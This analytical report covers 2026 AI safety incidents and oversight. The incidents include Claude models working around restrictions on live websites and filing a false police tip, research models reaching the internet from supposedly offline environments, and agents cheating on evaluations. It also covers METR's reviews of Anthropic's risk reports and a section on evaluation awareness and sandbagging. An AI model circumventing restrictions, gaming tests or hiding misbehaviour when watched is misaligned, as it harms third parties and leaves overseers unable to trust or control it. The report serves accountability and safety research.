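On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported further cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October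 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

### Pauses and offline tests

OpenAI paused work twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access despite any fixes OpenAI had made after July.

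Before it resumed, OpenAI rebuilt its training and testing environments to run offline and had its strongest models look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that the models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. A deliberate search is a better way to find such gaps than another break-in, but it cannot show how many remain, and OpenAI both ran the search and judged the results.

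*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's current arrangements. Frontier training has no live internet access, and the strongest models continually test the containment. The company prepares safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use, and reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure doesn't include the time it takes someone to notice a problem and give the order, and the agents in AISI's test were active for up to three days before anyone noticed.

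Researchers warned after the Hugging Face attack that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Testing a model offline may understate what it could do for a real attacker, who can look up documentation and download tools.

### What a table of scores would have missed

OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub leaves out cyber scores, but even a tracker that included them all would have been a poor guide to these events. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy range in every attempt, yet agents running on it took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A range score describes one agent working alone, whereas hundreds of agents shared their discoveries there, and some ran on an unreleased model that was unusually persistent.

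Scores also measure what a model can do when told to attack, while these incidents depended on what it did without permission. Such behavior can be rare enough for a short test to miss. In AISI's incident, it appeared in about 8 percent of runs. If every run carried that risk, a tester who did only five runs would have a 65 percent chance of never seeing it.

The same behavior can distort the scores. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get passing scores on tasks they could not solve. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Rising scores on a tracker could therefore reflect better hacking, better cheating or both, and readers would need an account of the transcripts to tell which.

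Anthropic's log would not have helped much either, because none of its goals was specifically to keep models being tested off the internet. Incident reports cover failures that nobody had set a goal for. They can also give dates, which let outsiders measure how quickly a company responded. AISI took seven days from detection to disclosure, while the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip about two months after it arrived. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for developers to report incidents quickly and for independent experts to check how they manage risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

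A count of incidents is a poor way to rank companies. If one developer searches all its transcripts and finds ten unsanctioned actions, while another searches a tenth of its transcripts and finds two, the second probably has the bigger problem despite reporting fewer incidents. To compare companies, readers also need to know how many runs each one examined and how it searched them.

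## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on how quickly each generation of models improves on the last, which a test of a single model, such as a cyber range or a biology quiz, cannot measure. The threshold matters because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on the other dangers in the company's policy sooner. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated the acceleration, based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data.

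### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. "Dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold, even if people still do much of the work. For that, the company must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate, and automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Faster progress from hiring more people or buying more computing power does not qualify. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues.

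Anthropic has two baselines for the usual rate. One is the rate it would expect today without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The new rate has to be double both.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In the policy's example, a developer triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for an effective gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, which a developer progressing at double the rate would achieve in one year.

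Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. If AI makes the researchers in this example twice as productive, and their algorithms therefore improve twice as fast, the algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year. Computing power still only triples, so the total gain is 27-fold. That is one and a half times the old rate, because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5. To reach 81 without buying computers any faster, the developer would need its algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three times their old rate of improvement.

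Even this assumes that twice as much research yields twice as much progress. In practice, researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and they tend to make the easy discoveries first. If the rate of algorithmic progress rose only with the square root of researchers' output, doubling that output would give a total gain of about 14-fold, or 1.2 times the old rate. Researchers would have to become nine times as productive to double the overall rate. For similar reasons, METR thought beforehand that a marked acceleration was unlikely.

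Large claims about productivity can therefore be true even if the pace of progress has changed only modestly. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, still calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa (2026) notes that others at METR disagree.

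Workers' own estimates are no easier to interpret. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic had suggested that Claude Mythos Preview made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this literally to mean that the model's help was worth as much as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The essay describes that as very unlikely.

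### From task tests to a trend line

Anthropic could more easily test whether a model can do individual research tasks, such as making a training program run faster. But according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best tests of this kind were saturated by August 2026. Even if a model passes them all, its developer cannot tell whether research as a whole is moving 1.2 times or three times as fast.

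A trend line across many models can address that question, if there is a scale that does not run out. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds with an item-response model, a method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The method gives each AI model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark, or standard test, a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The expected score is

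1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the scores at once.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would score about 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent, so equal steps in ability bring smaller gains as the benchmark saturates. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 3, the same models would score about 5, 12, 27 and 50 percent. Because some models have scores on both benchmarks, the index can place all the models on one scale. A developer can then replace a saturated benchmark without breaking the trend line, which OpenAI could not do when it changed the tests on its hub.

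The drawback is that the scale depends on the formula. Nobody has shown that a rise from 150 to 155 on such an index is as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 135. A different formula might stretch one part of the scale and turn a straight trend line into a curve. When Anthropic or METR reports that progress has doubled, it means scores on this particular scale are rising twice as fast.

Anthropic fitted a straight line through the scores of eight of its models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above the line. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests several possible reasons for Mythos Preview's high score. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might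 have been catching up after lagging on the index. The company might also have made an unusually large increase in computing power that it could not repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large.

It takes several models to rule out such explanations, and by then the research that produced those models is long over. If Anthropic's rate doubled on January 1, a model reflecting three months of faster work would be only 3.4 points above the old line. The uncertainty in one model's score can be larger. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Gemini 3 Pro scored 24 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 17 months earlier. At that pace, the interval spans about five months of progress. Training and testing add further delay.

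Faster progress also does not prove that AI caused the change. In April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, the best score on Epoch's index had already begun to rise 90 percent faster, almost double the earlier rate. Epoch links the change to these models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. To avoid misattributing such a change, Anthropic's policy also requires a plausible case that automation is responsible.

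### What Anthropic told the public

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that automated research posed little catastrophic risk. It relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR, and published only summaries of the results. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

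Anthropic was less confident in its August report, which covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems. Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025, but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

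Anthropic gave more specific estimates in its system cards. In September, according to thezvi, it put the speedup at at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was 1.7.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the next changes appeared in documents for investors. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares three versions of the same passage. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

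In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. It added that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. The card is compatible with the filing because it covered one model, while the filing covered where the company expected its research to go.

Zinner defends the use of expectations because a company that waited for a benchmark trend would make its safety decisions after the research they were meant to govern. That is a good reason to act early, but outsiders can't judge a forecast without seeing it, while they can at least compare a claim about past progress with past scores. Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

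A prospectus was also an odd place for a safety announcement, because people who follow the company's safety work would not normally look for news of a threshold among its warnings to shareholders. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate notice of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A prospectus does have one advantage over a policy page, since a false statement in it carries legal risk.

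Anthropic made the determination before it had finished the precautions it had planned for this threshold. Its system for monitoring all critical AI development was not due until January 1, 2027, and three weeks before the filing, the company had retired its alignment goal that had a set date. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

On November 5, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, promised a report with a fuller explanation "in the coming weeks". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the report would cover Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, where the company stood relative to the policy, and new safety measures. By December 5 there was no sign that Anthropic had published it.

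Anthropic announced new measures on November 30, in the second part of Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. It is delaying the start of training for its next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait.

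### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyze data.

METR's evaluators held about 15 interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, records of staff numbers and training compute, measurements of algorithmic efficiency, and forecasts for a future model. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share. METR believed the two employees it worked with most closely were the company's best-informed researchers on the subject. Their involvement made the assessment better informed, but METR depended on them for much of the data and some of the analysis.

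METR found that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speedup.

The figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. A progress tracker that covered only released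 models would allow the same argument.

With other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Based on these results and its other evidence, much of it unpublished, METR believes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

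METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR calls the 80 percent estimate substantially uncertain, and its public report omits most of the evidence behind it.

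Staff reported much larger effects in informal Slack polls. Employees using the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Under the square-root assumption above, even a true twelvefold gain would raise the overall pace by only about 2.2 times, which fits METR's estimate.

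In interviews, employees told METR that AI had mostly sped up research by assisting people and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

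METR also lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates how quickly the models' practical effects are growing. It could be too high because the index favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, and research often lacks such answers. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to an ordinary pace would look like acceleration.

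### An interval on both sides of two

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is good evidence of acceleration because it lies well above 1. It does not show whether the rate has doubled, because it includes values on both sides of that threshold, such as 1.7 and 2.3.

By a rough calculation, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 37 percent if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered at 1.9 and with the width of METR's interval. But METR's interval is slightly lopsided, and centering the curve on its logarithmic midpoint raises the chance to about 56 percent. Based on these data, the true figure is therefore roughly as likely to be above 2 as below it, and which is more likely depends on which of these reasonable methods is used.

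More data would narrow the interval only slowly, because the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of measurements. If the true figure were exactly 1.9, METR would need an interval about one-sixth as wide to rule out 2, which would take about 37 times as many models over the same period. Anthropic will never have that many, and by the time it had even a few more, the rate might have changed again.

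Whether Anthropic has to act now therefore depends on the burden of proof. It would have to act if the threshold counted as met until it could show that the rate was below double, but not if it could wait for proof that the rate was above double. For the threshold to be met, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling, but the policy doesn't specify how confident it must be in either case.

If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, as METR estimates, other causes account for the remaining 0.18, and without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.18 times the old rate. Its actual rate, 1.9, is only 1.6 times that. Read strictly, the policy requires double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI, so the company could be progressing twice as fast as it used to and still be below the threshold. But the policy's other requirement is only that automation plausibly account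 for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80 percent easily satisfies that.

People with similar information have reached different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic does not need to settle this because it chose to rely on expectations. A company that expects even faster progress can declare the threshold met without knowing whether the past year's figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

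### The August report in two versions

METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version made the acceleration look smaller. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that help from AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

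METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. At that rate, the ninefold yearly gain in the policy's example would become 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a full doubling. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

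Despite the difference, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. It also considers it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Readers of the public report in August had no reason to think the question was so close. They found out in November because METR had seen both versions and was free to publish the comparison.

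### What the redactions cover

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

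McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which "would make the risks METR is worried about worse." He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

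This argument is strong for research methods. If a technique had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it could double everyone else's, which nobody concerned about the speed of AI development would want. The argument is weaker for results that do not reveal how the company achieved them. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not communicate, and Anthropic based its November determination partly on what it expects from future models. Publishing a forecast of the index's slope, with an interval around it, would show competitors that Anthropic expects to move quickly, but they already know that from the filing.

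Commercial sensitivity may explain more of the redactions than safety does. A forecast of future models' scores would interest investors as well as rivals, and Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, two weeks after METR's report came out. thezvi credits the company with allowing the investigation at all and accepts heavy redactions as necessary to get a report. He thinks Congress should see the full version and endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

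## METR's reviews of company risk reports

METR could compare the two versions of Anthropic's August report because it was reviewing the section on automated research. The review was at least METR's fifth of an Anthropic risk assessment in just over a year. In a risk report, a company has to use its evidence to support a conclusion about danger, and someone who has seen the unpublished evidence can judge whether it supports that conclusion.

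### What a risk report must contain

Each report has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication. For every model in scope on that date, Anthropic must present its evidence on what the model can do and how it behaves, then describe the safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic estimates separately the risk that remains from each threat despite the safeguards, then gives an overall judgement.

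Under the policy, Anthropic must report the absolute level of risk. If it thinks one of its models poses a significant risk, it must say so, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous and its own adds little to the total. It may still cite competitors' models to justify going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. It must then also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

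Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from those described in its previous report, as happened with the contractors who worked without biological filters. It must also consider whether its decisions to use new models internally between reports still look reasonable given what it has learned since.

Specialists at the company draft the report, and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final version and could object if the public version were misleading.

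### The rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic chooses its reviewers after consulting the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The Trust gained this power on April 29, 2026, when Anthropic also authorized it to request reviews itself.

Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities, especially with how these tests can give misleading results. They also need reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not have family ties, a romantic relationship or a shared home with anyone at Anthropic.

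Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and may not remove material just because it is sensitive. It can divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section, and it expects to spend some time answering their questions.

Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days, so the board and the Trust may consider a report before the review is finished. Anthropic hopes to have the review finished first eventually. The comments must cover whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how the company could reduce the risks further.

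Reviewers also assess whether redactions are justified, without revealing the redacted text. At Larkfield, the invented developer, a reviewer might write that the company had no good reason to remove a detail about its virus test, and that this detail was the main reason the reviewer disagreed with the company. Readers still wouldn't know that the model had only one attempt at each question, but they would know not to rely on the score of 71 percent.

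Reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. The policy lets them publish anything else, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

Anthropic has to follow this full process only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. On the most natural reading, the chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board or the Trust can each decide alone whether a report is significantly redacted. If the Trust requests a review in other cases, the results may stay private.

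### Whether the November determination requires a review

Anthropic's statement to investors on November 10 that it had met the research threshold did not by itself trigger this duty, which applies to risk reports. The next risk report is not due until February 2027. Anthropic also based the determination on its overall progress and future models, not on a finding about any current model.

The February report is a harder case. On a narrow reading of the policy, Anthropic could redact the report heavily and avoid a mandatory review, as long as it maintained that no model in the report had crossed the threshold. But a company can also meet the threshold by doubling its rate of progress, which is a fact about the company rather than any one model. On the narrow reading, a speedup of any size might never lead to a review.

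The policy's text gives some support to a broader reading. A note under the threshold describes it as "intended to reflect our definition of highly capable models". Anthropic's summary of its plans for this threshold also includes risk reports with external review and sets no condition about redactions, although a footnote says the summary adds no commitments to those elsewhere in the policy. The rule makes more sense on the broader reading, because a company needs outside review more when its research is speeding up. Anthropic could settle the matter by announcing that it will obtain a full review of the February report.

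A company that judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold effectively decides whether it needs a reviewer. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. If Anthropic had agreed, and had counted its August report as significantly redacted, a full review would have been mandatory. METR reviewed the report's sections on misalignment and automated research anyway, but a full review would also have had to cover the third threat section, on chemical and biological weapons.

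### Four reviews compared

Anthropic started with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025 as practice for obligations that its policy might later impose. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with the training of its successors. Two other employees wrote an internal review, and METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on the same day as the report.

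Anthropic published the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on February 10, 2026. Its policy at the time required a written case on misalignment only for models above a certain level of research ability. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below that level, but because it found such decisions increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like, it had promised to write sabotage reports for its strongest models anyway. The version that METR (2026) reviewed included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public one.

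METR's other two reviews each covered one section of a broader risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the most recent of the four.

| Report and date of review | Access | Question | Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other material | Could the models' own actions contribute to a later catastrophe? | Risk low; some misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed | METR recommended incident tracking and more tests |
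| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, other unpublished material | The same, for a stronger model | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak | Anthropic had a revised version by March 3 |
| Research section of the February report, May 2026 | Unpublished material, some of it from an earlier review | Could Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automate research and cause a catastrophe? | Risk very low; report does not adequately support this | METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but still found the argument inadequate |
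| Misalignment section of the August report, October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Could misaligned models cause catastrophic harm? | Risk low; report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | Too early to tell; next report due by February 2027 |

METR reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of the Opus 4.6 report. It published both reviews and recommended the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. Someone who read only the second might not realize how much Anthropic had needed to fix. METR did the same in May. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* takes the expected changes into account and still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

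The models METR reviewed were already in use, so the reviews could not affect their release. METR published its May review more than nine weeks after the February report, and by then Anthropic had released the stronger Mythos Preview. The October review came at least seven weeks after the August report. The 30-day target applies to full reviews and runs from the day the reviewer receives the report, so these dates don't show that anyone missed it. But a mandatory review that took as long could also appear after a stronger model was already in use.

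### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it

In May, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had evidence beyond what was in Anthropic's report, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was flawed. METR's earlier research had also found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to this sort of survey.

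Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Suppose a company asks 20 of its researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. If 19 answer no and one leaves the question blank, reporting 20 noes could hide the only yes. Even if all 20 answered no and were a random sample of a large staff, up to 14 percent of all the company's researchers could still think the answer is yes, at 95 percent confidence.

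METR's other objection was that Anthropic's account of the threat overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR later found that Anthropic had sped up since October 2025, four months before the report. This strengthened the objection, although AI was probably only part of the cause at first.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. An example with invented numbers shows how much such evidence can matter. Suppose a reader first thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A staff survey is reassuring for 90 percent of harmless models but also for 75 percent of dangerous ones, so a reassuring result lowers the chance only to 17 percent. The model then spends weeks in public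 use without showing dangerous abilities. If that would happen with 95 percent of harmless models but only 5 percent of dangerous ones, the chance falls to about 1 percent. The reader now agrees with the company almost entirely because of evidence that its argument did not include.

Evidence from public use arrives only after a model is released. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic could not have used that evidence when it decided to release the model. A lack of public reports may also mean little if a company automates its research in private, because outsiders might not hear about it for months.

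Jurkovic and colleagues also reached a mixed verdict in October. Three of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that Anthropic could probably limit the harm from several less extreme kinds of misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

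The difference will matter more with stronger models. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can act covertly, has harmful aims, and isn't stopped by the company. If the company puts the probability of the first at 5 percent, the second given the first at 10 percent, and the third given both at 20 percent, it gets a total risk of 0.1 percent. A reviewer who trusts only the first figure can conclude only that the risk is at most 5 percent, though the company and the reviewer might both call it low. If the next model has a 60 percent chance of being able to act covertly and the other figures stay the same, the company's estimate rises to 1.2 percent, but the reviewer's upper limit rises to 60 percent. METR's agreement about the July 2026 models therefore doesn't extend to their successors.

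Access to the private report also made METR less confident in Anthropic's monitoring, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Someone reading only the public report could have found the same flaws in its reasoning but could not have known about those examples.

The wording of METR's verdicts makes it hard to track the risk over time. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, and that the risk from misalignment was "low" for the July models. This suggests an increase, but neither phrase has a number attached, so readers cannot tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

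### Models that suspect a test

METR's main disagreement with the Opus 4.6 report concerned *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic placed the model in situations where it could misbehave and recorded what it did. If the model behaved well because it suspected a test, the results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

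A hypothetical model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. The company runs 200 tests. If the model suspects none of them, the chance that it passes them all is about 1 in 29,000. If it recognizes 90 percent of the tests, only 20 still seem real, and the chance rises to 36 percent. If it recognizes 99 percent, the chance is 90 percent.

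Outside evaluators have less reason than the company to overlook bad results, but a model can recognize their tests too. They may also find it harder than the company does to imitate real work there, because they usually lack its code and data. If they ran another 200 tests on the model that recognizes 99 percent of tests, it would still have an 81 percent chance of passing all 400. Clean results from both the company and outside evaluators can therefore be much weaker evidence than they appear.

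Evaluation awareness also affects capability tests, because a model could *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, writes that Anthropic's August report considers several ways this could happen. A person could instruct the model to sandbag, or the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. This matters for METR's October verdict, which depended on the models' limited abilities, because testers might underestimate a model that sandbagged.

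Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but they will miss any suspicions the model does not write down. METR (2025) had raised a related concern in the pilot review, that Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this being obvious in the tests. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities, and the possibility only slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion.

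Misbehavior seen in real use offers a partial check on alignment assessments. METR knew of some minor misaligned behavior by Opus 4.6 that the alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. A company could make the same inference more systematically. If users report five kinds of misbehavior and an earlier assessment had found three of them, the assessment may catch around 60 percent of such behavior. With only five cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Users are also most likely to notice behavior that a model is not trying to hide, so the method is least informative about hidden misbehavior, which is the most worrying kind.

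Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but Kumari reports that the company considers its measures of evaluation awareness imperfect and accepts that models may recognize tests more often than its researchers believe. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR had recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply.

### The four-company pilot

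For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing one that a company had written. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. METR studied the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission, between February 16 and March 16.

The companies gave METR access to unreleased models and unpublished information. This access matters because agents inside a company could do harm before the public knows about the model they run on, and the company may not publish a system card until it releases that model. METR also studied four companies over the same month, so it could compare them, which Anthropic could not do in a report on its own models.

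Private reports accompanied the public one, and the companies approved what METR published. Private reports are useful for describing weaknesses that an attacker or a model could exploit, but the public cannot check whether the company fixed them. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise. METR could not give as strong an assurance in November, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its estimate of acceleration.

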